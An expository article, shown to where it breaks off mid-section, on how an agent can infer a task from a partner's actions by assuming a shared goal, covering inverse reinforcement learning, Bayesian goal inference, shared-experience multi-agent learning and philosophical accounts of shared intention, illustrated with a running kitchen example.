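# Learning a task from a partner's actions by assuming a shared goal

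## A partner's actions as demonstrations: the basic idea

When two agents work on a task and only one of them knows what the task is, the other can often find out by watching its partner, as long as they share a goal. Researchers study versions of this inference in robotics, multi-agent reinforcement learning (where several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment) and the psychology of cooperation.

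A new helper is starting a shift in a restaurant kitchen, and nobody has told her what the table ordered. Her colleague is thinly slicing a lot of onions and has a wide pot of butter over a low flame. Then he starts cutting thick slices of bread. The helper knows the menu. Half the dishes on it use onions, but the butter and slow heat rule out the salads, and the bread makes it almost certain that he is making onion soup, so she fetches the cheese and a grater.

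She had no recipe, and nobody praised or corrected her. She relied on her colleague's actions, the menu, and the belief that he was cooking for the same table as she was. If he had been making his own lunch, she would have learned nothing about the order, however closely she watched. While he sliced onions, she fetched cheese rather than copying him, which was the right thing to do because she had understood what the onions were for.

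The helper is the *learner*, the agent that watches in order to find out what the task is or how to do it. Her colleague is the *partner*, the other agent (human or artificial) acting in the same environment. Her belief about his aim is the *shared-intent assumption*, which is that the partner is maximising the same objective as the learner. This phrase is a description, not an established technical term. The related established term, "shared intentionality", means something stronger. According to the entry *Shared Intentionality* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who act jointly may begin with a joint commitment, which entitles each to rebuke the other for not playing their part. The helper needs no such commitment, and she could make her assumption about a colleague who had not noticed her. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) instead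 measures shared intentionality as the percentage of training episodes in which two agents pursue the same cooperative goal. That measure describes both agents' goals, whereas the shared-intent assumption is one agent's belief and can be false.

### States, actions, rewards and shared rewards

A *state* is the situation at one moment: what is on the counter, how hot the pot is. An *action* is something an agent can do there, such as stirring or turning down the flame. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that an agent passes through, usually written $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state, and it may be a matter of probabilities. The *reward function*, $r(s,a)$, scores states and actions. An agent that pursues a reward function tries to make the expected total

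$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

as large as possible, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the kitchen, $r$ might be 1 at the moment the right dish reaches the table and 0 at every other moment. The helper does not know this function. She has to act well under it anyway.

With two agents, the reward depends on what both of them do, and each agent might in principle have its own reward function. In a *common-payoff game*, all agents receive the same reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this condition as $R_i(\mathbf{a}) = R_j(\mathbf{a})$ for every pair of agents $i$ and $j$ and every joint action $\mathbf{a}$, meaning every combination of the agents' actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that "optimal" is unambiguous only under this reward structure.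 When rewards differ, a joint action can be best for one agent and poor for another. The helper can treat evidence about what her colleague is maximising as evidence about what she should maximise only because they share the same reward.

Agents that share a payoff do not necessarily behave alike, and they may not all know what the payoff is. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) points out that even agents following the same policy can act differently, because the policy's choice depends on the state. An agent that does receive the shared reward may still learn slowly from it, since it is hard to work out which agent's actions earned it. *Reinforcement Learning* lists this credit assignment problem among the difficulties of games with a common payoff. A partner who already knows the task is therefore a valuable source of information even for a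 learner that gets some reward.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, built an artificial version of the kitchen example. Two agents move about a five-by-five grid that holds ten pieces of fruit. They share one reward, which depends on collecting the right kind, lemons or plums. One agent, the "principal", receives the name of the fruit as part of its observations. The other, the "assistant", does not, and has to infer it from how the principal moves. The assistant sees no reward until the task is over, but it learned to interpret a principal's movements in earlier training on many such tasks, where it did receive rewards.

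### Two ways to learn from a demonstration

A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the learner uses as evidence of what the task is or how to do it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides methods for learning from demonstrations into two main families.

*Behavioural cloning* is copying. The learner trains a policy to choose, in each state, the action that the demonstrator chose there. Given $N$ recorded pairs of state and action, a common version adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

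$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

which is small when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. If the colleague, faced ten times with softening onions, stirred nine times and added butter once, a sufficiently flexible clone stirs with probability 0.9 and adds butter with probability 0.1. Nothing in the calculation refers to soup. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the price of this simplicity: the method assumes that the expert acts optimally and that one can take the correct action for a state directly from the data. A clone is also fragile away from the recorded states. One small mistake leads to a situation that no demonstration covers, where the next mistake is likelier, and so the errors compound.

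*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function instead. The learner looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, then works out its own best policy for that function. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the difference as one between learning *how* an expert solves a task and learning *why* the expert behaves that way. The helper was reasoning about why. The weakness of this approach is that several explanations usually fit the same behaviour. For the first few minutes, a reward for onion soup and a reward for onion tart would explain the slicing equally well, and only the bread distinguished them. IRL also needs an assumption about the demonstrator. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the classical assumption, which is that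 the observed trajectory earns the most reward.

IRL usually suits a learner that works alongside its partner better than copying does, because the learner's next useful action is often something the partner is not doing. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) say in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* that their learner is not meant to mimic its partner, because good cooperation may require the two to perform "entirely different tasks". Copying is most useful when the learner will later take over the partner's job.

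### What separates a partner's trajectory from a training demonstration

Both methods developed around purpose-made datasets. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's definition, the expert "provides a dataset" and the learner starts from it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* represents such a dataset as pairs of a trajectory and a context, where the context may be a description of the task. The helper has the trajectory but not the description, so she has to infer what the makers of an ordinary dataset can write down.

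Engineers can also choose which demonstrations go into the training data. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) observes that recent robot systems trained by behavioural cloning all rely on the assumption that their demonstrations are worth imitating. Engineers put a good deal of work into making that assumption true, which they call curation. *CUPID* (2025) defines curation as identifying the demonstration data that maximises the trained policy's performance when the robot runs it, either by removing redundant or harmful demonstrations or by selecting which new ones to add.

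Even successful demonstrations can be bad to copy, including those made by people who know that a robot will learn from them. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) started with sets of only successful demonstrations, as their method requires. They trained a robot policy on the whole set, let it try the task, and trained a classifier to tell the states of successful attempts from those of failed ones. They then ran the original demonstrations through the classifier, discarded those with a low average predicted chance of success, and trained again. The success rate was 15 to 35 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained on the full set. In one of their examples, a person picks up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, which works for the person, but the spoon tends to slip out of the robot's grip. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics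 Do to Your Policy* (2026) also cites earlier work in which the operator's skill accounted for a large fraction of the variation in how well the trained policies performed.

Nobody does any of this for the helper. If her colleague scorches the first batch of onions and starts again, she sees that batch too, and has to decide for herself whether her colleague wanted dark onions.

His purpose also differs from a demonstrator's. He is trying to get the dish out, and the efficient way to do that may be a poor lesson. He skips tasting the stock because he made it yesterday, and he never opens the ladle drawer because he already has a ladle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who makes a cup of coffee quickly while a robot watches. This is a good way to get coffee but an inefficient way to teach the robot, which never learns where the spare beans are or what to do when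 something goes wrong.

The most awkward difference is that the learner may have helped to produce the behaviour it treats as evidence. Kleine Büning and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which a human walks towards a target whose location only the human knows, and the learner can unlock doors. The human's path depends on which doors are open. Suppose the learner has unlocked only the north door, and the human goes through it. The target may lie to the north, or it may lie to the east with the north door as the only way round. If an east door had also been open, the same step would have been far more informative. This problem does not arise in standard IRL, because the environment stays fixed while the expert acts. Here the learner has to interpret each observation in light of what it was doing at the time. In the kitchen, a colleague who uses the bread because the helper happened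 to leave it by his elbow gives her much weaker evidence that the goal is soup than one who crosses the room for it.

Despite these drawbacks, a partner's behaviour has the advantage of concerning the present task, in the present kitchen. Designers usually define and collect demonstrations before training begins, which Woodward and colleagues note is when people are least certain what information would help the learner. A partner's actions arrive while the learner is working and can use them, although this also means the learner must act before it has seen enough of them.

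### The argument in five premises

The inference from "my partner did this" to "this is a demonstration for me" has several steps, and it helps to write them out.

1. The partner's goal is the learner's goal.
2. The partner knows the task and does it well.
3. The partner's actions carry information that the learner did not supply.
4. The learner has the right model of why the partner chose those actions.
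5. What is right for the partner carries over to the learner.

Therefore the partner's trajectory is a demonstration of the task for the learner.

Later sections test these premises, none of which has to hold perfectly. For example, the helper may only think it likely that her colleague read the order correctly. She can then use a Bayesian update, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, to work out how confident to be about the soup. But each premise can fail while the other four hold, and the failures look different.

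The first premise is the shared-intent assumption. Much of the relevant research builds in this assumption, so it cannot count as evidence for it. For example, ad hoc teamwork is the study of cooperating with a partner one has not met or trained with. Its problem definition lets each agent have its own reward function, but *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) reports that the vast majority of existing work gives the learner and all its teammates the same one. "The same goal" is also ambiguous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that learns from someone's morning routine that the person wants coffee should not start wanting coffee for itself. The robot and the person should share the goal of the person getting coffee.

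The second premise assumes both that the partner knows the task and that the partner performs it well, but either can be true without the other. A colleague who misread the order may make an excellent onion soup for a table that asked for salad, and the better he cooks, the more convincingly he misleads anyone trying to infer the order from his actions. In some of the maze cases studied by Kleine Büning and colleagues, the human partner knows exactly where the target is but still takes wrong turns.

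The third premise fails when the partner is following the learner. If the colleague also missed the order and reached for the bread only because he saw the helper with the cheese, his action gives her no new evidence about what was ordered. It will still feel like confirmation to her, and both of them can become quite sure of the wrong dish.

As for the fourth, a man who opens the fridge may want cream, may be checking whether there is any, or may be showing the learner where it is. The movement is the same in all three cases, but the learner should draw a different conclusion in each. This is a practical problem because, as work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning shows, a partner who shares the goal and knows that the learner is watching has a reason to depart from the quickest way of doing the task.

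How much the fifth premise matters depends on what the learner wants to learn from the trajectory. The helper could infer that the dish is soup because her colleague's actions were right for him and the soup was for both of them; the actions did not also have to be right for her. She needs the fifth premise once she wants to know how to do something and picks up a knife to slice as he does. Then it matters whether she is left-handed, whether her knife is as sharp as his, and whether the soup needs a second person slicing onions.

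## How a partner's actions become evidence about the task

The helper inferred that the dish was onion soup by asking which dishes would make it sensible to slice onions. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does the same with probabilities. The learner starts with a set of possible goals and an assumed model of how its partner chooses actions given a goal. It then shifts its belief towards the goals that make the observed actions likely.

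### The update

The learner starts with a *prior* $P(\theta)$, the probability it gives each goal $\theta$, such as soup or salad, before it has seen anything. The prior can favor some goals over others. For example, a helper who knows that the restaurant sells four soups for every salad should give soup a prior of 80%. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from descriptions in ordinary language, gives a higher prior to goals that the agent can reach by a shorter plan.

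The learner also needs $Q_\theta(s,a)$, the expected total reward under goal $\theta$ if the partner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. Slicing onions has a high value if the goal is soup and a low one if the goal is fruit salad. To compute these values, the learner has to know how the environment behaves, since the value of sliced onions depends on what can be done with them next.

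A *noisily rational* partner chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a'))}.$$

Better actions are likelier but not certain, and the number $\beta$ sets how much likelier they are. Many papers call this model Boltzmann rationality. After watching a trajectory $\tau$, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

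$$P(\theta \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\theta) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta') \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta')}.$$

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses this model of the demonstrator. The paper leaves out the probabilities of the environment moving from one state to the next, because they are the same under every goal and cancel out. For example, butter melts at the same rate whatever the colleague is cooking. Multiplying the terms together assumes that his slips are independent of one another.

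### Soup or salad

Suppose the menu has only two dishes, soup and salad, and the helper gives each a probability of one half. At each moment her colleague can either melt butter or wash lettuce. If the order is soup, melting butter is worth 1 more than washing lettuce, and if the order is salad, washing lettuce is worth 1 more. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose he washes lettuce.

A cook who wants salad does this with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$. One who wants soup does it with probability $1/(e+1) \approx 0.27$. So the helper's new probability for salad is

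$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73.$$

Only the difference between the two values affects the result, so *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) writes the two-option case as a logistic function of $\beta$ times the difference in reward. In the kitchen, each lettuce he washes multiplies the odds on salad by $e^\beta$, or about 2.7. From even odds, two lettuces raise the helper's belief in salad to 88% and three raise it to 95%. This assumes the values stay 1 apart, though in a real kitchen the third lettuce would be worth less than the first. If he then melts some butter, her belief in salad falls back to 88%. If she had started at 80% for soup, the three lettuces would have brought her only to 83% for salad.

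All of these are probabilities about the colleague's goal. The calculation compares what he would do if he wanted salad with what he would do if he wanted soup, and it ends with a 95% probability that he wants salad. What the helper needs is the probability that salad is the dish *she* should be working on. With $\theta_P$ for the partner's goal and $\theta_L$ for the learner's,

$$P(\theta_L \mid \tau) = \sum_{\theta_P} P(\theta_L \mid \theta_P)\, P(\theta_P \mid \tau).$$

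The shared-intent assumption sets the first factor, the probability that the two goals match, to 1. If the helper is 95% sure that her partner wants salad, she is then 95% sure that their shared task is salad. The partner's trajectory affects only the second factor. Seeing him use more lettuce makes her surer of what he wants, but it isn't evidence that she should have the same goal. If he is making his own lunch, she is 95% sure only of what he is making for himself.

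### How much weight one action should carry

At $\beta = 0$ the partner picks every action with equal probability whatever its goal, so its actions carry no information and the helper keeps its prior. As $\beta$ grows, the partner chooses the best action more reliably. Seeing the partner wash one lettuce raises the helper's confidence about the goal to 95% at $\beta = 3$ and past 99% at $\beta = 5$.

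An imperfect partner can be more informative than a perfect one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) works out what happens as the assumed $\beta$ goes to infinity. The learner discards every goal under which the observed choice was not the best one. The goals under which it was the only best choice keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the prior. For example, if every soup on the menu starts with onions and no salad does, seeing a flawless cook start with onions rules out the salads but doesn't change how likely each soup is relative to the others.

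Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove an extreme version of this in *Human irrationality*. There are problems with one state, two actions and any number of goals in which a perfectly rational policy reveals nothing about the goal, while a noisily rational policy identifies it completely. For example, slicing onions might be better than slicing leeks by 1, 2 or 3, depending on which of three soups is being made. A perfectly rational cook always slices onions. A noisily rational cook with $\beta = 1$ slices onions 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so a learner can identify the soup from his rate of mistakes. But the learner must know $\beta$ and observe enough actions to estimate that rate, and three would not be enough.

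The same paper has a less contrived example, in which a simulated driver with one of four possible sets of preferences merges into traffic. When the driver plans seven steps ahead, it merges in much the same way under all four, so the learner does about as well as if it had guessed among them. When the driver plans only three steps ahead, it goes off the road to overtake if its preferences put enough weight on speed, and the learner is left roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two sets. The learner can infer this much because it has the right model of the driver's short-sightedness. In other simulations, Chan and colleagues gave the learner the standard noisily rational model of a human who was in fact systematically biased, and the learner could end up worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

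Even when the noisily rational model is right, Ghosal and colleagues find that guessing $\beta$ too high does more harm than guessing it too low. When the partner makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true goal shrinks exponentially with the assumed $\beta$. Suppose a colleague's real $\beta$ is 1, so that on soup nights he washes lettuce first 27% of the time. A helper who assumes $\beta = 1$ and sees him wash lettuce is 73% sure he is making salad, and over many nights she is right 73% of the time. A helper who assumes $\beta = 5$ is more than 99% sure but is still wrong 27% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues got a similar result in gridworlds, small maps of squares that an agent moves around. With few demonstrations, their learner did best when it assumed a less rational expert than the real one.

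The learner also cannot infer $\beta$ from behaviour alone. The model contains only the product $\beta Q$, so a careful cook who cares a little about the dish and a careless cook who cares a lot produce the same actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating $\beta$ requires a "calibration reward function", meaning a task whose reward the learner already knows. The helper could watch her colleague make a dish she knows well and count his mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets $\beta$ vary from case to case, with lower values where bias is likely to have distorted the person's judgement. The helper might, for example, trust her colleague's actions less during the rush.

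*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions one reason, besides convenience, that researchers like the model. Among all the distributions that match certain facts about the observed behaviour, it has the maximum entropy, so it adds as little as possible beyond those facts. The paper also points out that other models of noisy choice are plausible. One can instead suppose that people pick the best option after their values have been randomly perturbed.

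A more practical weakness is that the model assumes slips are independent. A cook who walks to the cellar for cream, finds none and walks back has made one mistake, but the model counts every step of the walk as a separate slip. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models the partner as a planner that thinks a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again. This method infers goals even from trajectories that include failure and backtracking, and does so more accurately than the Bayesian IRL methods tested in the paper.

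### Three uses of the same trajectory

A learner can use what it has watched in several ways, each requiring different information. It can infer the goal, copy the partner's policy, or, if it can see how well each action turned out, train on the partner's experience as if it were its own.

| Use | What the learner must see | What it must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the policy | The partner's states and actions | That the partner's action is also right for the learner |
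| Infer the reward, then plan | The partner's states and actions | Possible goals, how the environment works, how the partner chooses, and that the goal is shared |
| Train on the partner's experience | The partner's observations, actions and rewards, and in some methods its action probabilities | That the same action would have worked out similarly for the learner |

Copying is the cheapest, since it needs neither a list of dishes nor a value for $\beta$.

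A learner that infers the reward picks the action with the highest value averaged over its beliefs, $\sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \tau)\, Q_\theta(s,a)$. Suppose making dressing is worth 1 if the order is salad and 0 if it is soup, while setting out clean bowls is worth 0.8 either way. After the helper sees one washed lettuce, dressing is worth 0.73 on average, so she should set out bowls. After two, it is worth 0.88, so she should start on the dressing. A learner that kept only its best guess would have started on the dressing after the first lettuce. Bajgar and colleagues want a full distribution over rewards for this kind of reason. They also regard knowledge of the environment as a crucial advantage of IRL over behavioural cloning, because it lets the learner draw conclusions about situations the expert never visited.

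### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

The inference is harder than the two-dish menu suggests. If the helper had started from every possible reward function, no amount of watching would have singled one out. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. First, a reward that is the same for everything makes all behaviour optimal, so a colleague with no preferences might also wash lettuce. Second, doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged. Third, the same behaviour can be optimal under two quite different rewards. For example, a man who cooks with butter in a kitchen that has no oil may want butter specifically, or may want any fat.

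Noise removes some of this ambiguity. If the learner knows $\beta$, doubling the rewards changes how often it should expect a slip. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise what remains when the learner has unlimited data from a noisily rational partner. Part of it is *potential shaping*. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with 0 for states where the task is over, and add

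$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. In the kitchen this could be a bonus for reaching the state "onions sliced", which the cook pays back on leaving it. Over a whole trajectory the terms cancel, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the cook started. Every plan's total shifts by the same amount, so the cook behaves identically, and the helper cannot tell whether he likes having sliced onions or only likes soup.

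She also doesn't need to know, because the best way to help is the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result in the application at hand. In the butter example, the ambiguity matters once the helper finds a bottle of oil in the store cupboard. The best way to help then depends on whether her colleague wants butter or any fat, and nothing he did while there was no oil can show which is right. Skalse and colleagues also prove a result for rewards that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. If an action has different outcome probabilities in a new environment, the data may place no constraint on its expected reward there. A learner that works alongside its partner can face this problem, because its help changes what is possible.

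Watching the partner in more varied circumstances helps reduce the ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that behaviour in a single task can never identify the reward, but that, in its setting, two rewards that lead to the same best behaviour in every task can differ only by a constant. A narrow prior also helps. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone can fully eliminate the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The helper's menu is one such domain, and much of the helper's 95% comes from there being only two dishes on it.

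### Training on the partner's experience

If the learner can see the partner's rewards, it can skip the question of what the partner wants. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with several agents that all learn at the same time. In an actor-critic method, each agent trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate $V(o)$ of the total reward it can expect after observing $o$ (the critic). For a step on which agent $k$ observed $o^k$, took action $a^k$, received reward $r^k$ and then observed $o'^k$, agent $i$ can use its own critic to compute

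$$\delta_i^k = r^k + \gamma V_i(o'^k) - V_i(o^k),$$

which is positive if the step went better than agent $i$'s critic predicted. Agent $i$ then adjusts its policy $\pi_i$ to minimise

$$-\log \pi_i(a^i \mid o^i)\,\delta_i^i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{\pi_i(a^k \mid o^k)}{\pi_k(a^k \mid o^k)}\, \log \pi_i(a^k \mid o^k)\,\delta_i^k .$$

The first term is ordinary learning from the agent's own step. The second resembles the behavioural cloning loss because it contains the log probability that agent $i$ gives to another agent's action, but this log probability is multiplied by $\delta_i^k$. Agent $i$ therefore moves towards the other agent's actions when they turned out well and away from them when they turned out badly, which a pure copier cannot do. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much other agents' experience counts, and Christianos and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$.

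The fraction is an *importance weight*. It corrects for the fact that the other agent chose its actions by its own policy, so some actions appear more often than they would if agent $i$ were choosing. If the other agent turns left with probability 0.8 and agent $i$ would do so with probability 0.4, each left turn gets a weight of 0.5. In the experiments, most weights lay between 0.5 and 1.5, which suggests that the agents had learned similar but not identical policies.

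Christianos and colleagues tested the method in four environments where rewards are rare. In the first, at least two of three predators must reach a prey together. In the second, a team of marines in the game StarCraft gets a reward only at the end, based on whether it won. In the third, agents of different skill levels gather food, some of which they can lift only together. In the fourth, warehouse robots earn a reward for each requested shelf they deliver. The two main baselines were agents that each learned alone and agents that all trained a single shared policy. They also compared the method with QMIX, MADDPG and ROMA, three established multi-agent methods. The table gives average final returns over five runs.

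| Task | Each learns alone | One shared policy | Shared experience | Best of QMIX, MADDPG, ROMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 2.04 |
| StarCraft marines | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, large grid | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Foraging, full cooperation | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 20 | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 11 | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 | 0.01 |

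Sharing experience beat both baselines in every row, but the StarCraft result is not a success because the marines had learned to run away. QMIX's result of 0.79 varied so much between runs that its lead is uncertain. Christianos and colleagues suggest that agents learning alone hold each other back by improving at different rates. A warehouse robot that learns early makes all the deliveries, leaving the others fewer chances to find out what earns a reward. Agents with a single shared policy avoid that problem but cannot develop different behaviours.

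The helper could not use this method, because she sees no rewards. The importance weights also require the probability with which the partner chose each action, which one program can pass to another but a cook cannot report. Christianos and colleagues tried a version based on Q-learning that needs no such probabilities, but it still needs the rewards, and sharing made less difference to it. Both versions share experience rather than infer a goal from behaviour. No goal $\theta$ appears in the loss, so the agent improves its policy without estimating what its partner wanted.

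The method's derivation assumes that the agents are alike enough that if two of them swapped places, their rewards and the environment's responses would swap too. It also treats the other agents as part of the environment and each agent's reward as depending only on its own action. This second assumption is at best an approximation for predators that must arrive together, so support for the method in that case comes from the experiments.

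Tuynman and Ortner (2022), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, give a theoretical measure of what shared experience is worth. *Regret* is the reward an agent misses while learning. After $T$ steps it is $T\rho^* - \sum_t r_t$, where $\rho^*$ is the best achievable average reward per step. In their setting $N$ agents face the same environment, each agent's actions affect only its own transitions, and all of them see everyone's observations. For one agent learning alone, the standard guarantee is that regret grows no faster than about

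$$D S \sqrt{A T},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between. For $N$ agents learning separately, the guarantees add up to $N$ times this. When they share, the bound on their total regret is only about $\sqrt{N}$ times it. Four agents that pool their observations thus have a guarantee half as large as four that do not. These are worst-case bounds, so the regret that agents actually suffer need not fall by the same factor.

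The gain comes from learning how the environment works. An agent's uncertainty about where an action leads shrinks with the square root of the number of times the action has been tried, and pooling lets each agent count the others' tries as well as its own. The agents do not need the same reward function for this. The helper can learn where the cellar stairs go by watching the colleague use them, whatever the colleague went down for. If the agents' rewards differ, the result holds as long as $N$ is smaller than $D\sqrt{S}$. If they share one reward function, they can also pool their reward observations, and this condition is no longer needed. However, the guarantee covers only the total across agents. Tuynman and Ortner point out that one agent's samples may be of little use to another, as when the colleague spends the evening in a part of the kitchen where the helper has no work to do.

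## What has to be shared: the same payoff, the same kind of goal or an overlapping goal

When the helper decided that salad was 95% likely to be *her* task, she assumed that her colleague's goal matched her own. But two agents can "have the same goal" in several ways, and what a learner can conclude from its partner's actions depends on which one applies.

| Relation | What each agent is after | In the kitchen |
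|---|---|---|
| Common payoff | One reward, which both receive | Both succeed when the soup reaches the table |
| Parallel goal | The same reward function, applied to each agent's own situation | Each is making their own lunch, and both want soup |
| Overlapping goal | The same features of the world, weighted differently | Both want fast service and a clean kitchen, but he cares more about speed |
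| Shared intention | Acting together, whatever each gets out of it | They have agreed to make the soup together |

### Whose coffee?

The coffee example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse a common payoff with a parallel goal. Suppose a robot has watched a person's morning routine and correctly inferred that the person wants coffee. Let $x_P$ be 1 when the person has coffee and 0 otherwise, and let $x_R$ be the same for the robot. The person's reward is $r_P = x_P$. The robot could now take on either of two rewards:

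$$r_R = x_R \quad \text{(a parallel goal)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_R = x_P \quad \text{(a common payoff)}.$$

Watching the person for more mornings will not tell the robot which goal to adopt, because the person's behaviour is evidence only about $r_P$. A robot that has learned the reward function perfectly but adopts the parallel goal pours coffee for itself. If only one cup is left in the pot, it competes with the person and takes the cup the person wanted.

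Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by fixing the robot's objective in advance as maximizing the human's reward. In their cooperative game, both players receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ at every step, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and only the human knows $\theta$. Learning about $\theta$ changes what the robot does for the human but cannot make it seek coffee for itself.

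If the learner and its partner share a payoff, the learner can conclude that whatever the partner is trying to bring about is worth bringing about by any available means. It should also account for what the partner has already achieved: once a person has a cup of coffee, the robot has no reason to make another. The learner must still identify the goal correctly. A person who enjoys making coffee may be maximising "I made coffee" rather than "I have coffee", and the robot can't distinguish these goals from the person's behaviour until somebody else brings them a cup.

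When a learner and partner have parallel goals, the partner's success doesn't complete the learner's task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes the philosopher John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who each run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. A visitor who hasn't noticed the shelter can find it by watching where the others run, even if they don't care whether she gets wet. Copying them is also the right thing to do, though it usually isn't for the kitchen helper. But she stays dry only if she reaches the shelter herself. Agents with identical reward functions can also be rivals. If the shelter holds only ten people, she will get wet if ten others reach it first.

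So she can infer that what works for the runners would work for her, provided that she can do what they do and there is room, but not that helping one of them would benefit her. In the gridworld Goal Cycle, for example, each agent earns its own reward for visiting the same tiles in the same order. Christianos and colleagues let agents train on each other's experience, assuming that swapping two agents swaps their rewards. This symmetry is also closer to a parallel goal than to a common payoff.

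The first premise, that the partner's goal is the learner's goal, is therefore too imprecise. A learner needs only a parallel goal to find out where the reward is and how to get it, but it needs a common payoff to work out how to help the partner.

### Committing to act together

The runners in the park do not share an intention, even though they all want the same thing and may take care not to collide. Philosophers disagree about what else sharing an intention requires. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, starts from small cases like singing a duet or walking somewhere together. He sets aside cases where one person has authority over the other, including a language teacher guiding a novice. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out his later conditions. Each person intends that *we* do the thing, and that we do it because each of us intends it,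 and each responds to the other's plans and actions along the way. Gilbert, in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, objects to building shared intentions out of personal ones. On her account, people share an intention only when they are jointly committed to intending it "as a body", and nobody can withdraw from that commitment alone.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues have studied how this ability develops in children and how it might have evolved. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's summary of this work, each participant must have the goal of acting together, both must know that they share this goal, and each must have a role to coordinate with the other's.

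The helper can identify the soup whether or not she and her colleague share an intention, but if they do, she can infer more from what he does. When he puts cheese and a grater on the counter and turns back to the stove, she can infer that grating the cheese is her part of the job. If he were making his own lunch, the same movements would suggest only that he meant to grate the cheese later. A shared intention also lets her expect him to keep working until the soup is served, even if he has already eaten.

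Experiments with children suggest that people do persist in this way. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022) review several of them in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*. Toddlers of 18 months tried to re-engage an adult who had stopped cooperating halfway through a task. Three-year-olds who got their own reward early kept working until their partner had one too. Chimpanzees in a similar position stopped helping once they had their share, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes a dispute over whether great apes form joint commitments. A partner who stops once he has his own reward also stops demonstrating the task, and a learner could mistake this for a sign that the task is finished.

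Tang and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to whether commitment adds anything when players already share a payoff. Eleven groups of three students played a hunting game in which each student steered a disc around a screen to chase one, two or four computer-controlled "stags". The stags were faster than the hunters, so the hunters did best by chasing one stag together. The whole group earned a point whenever any player touched a stag, and the players did not communicate.

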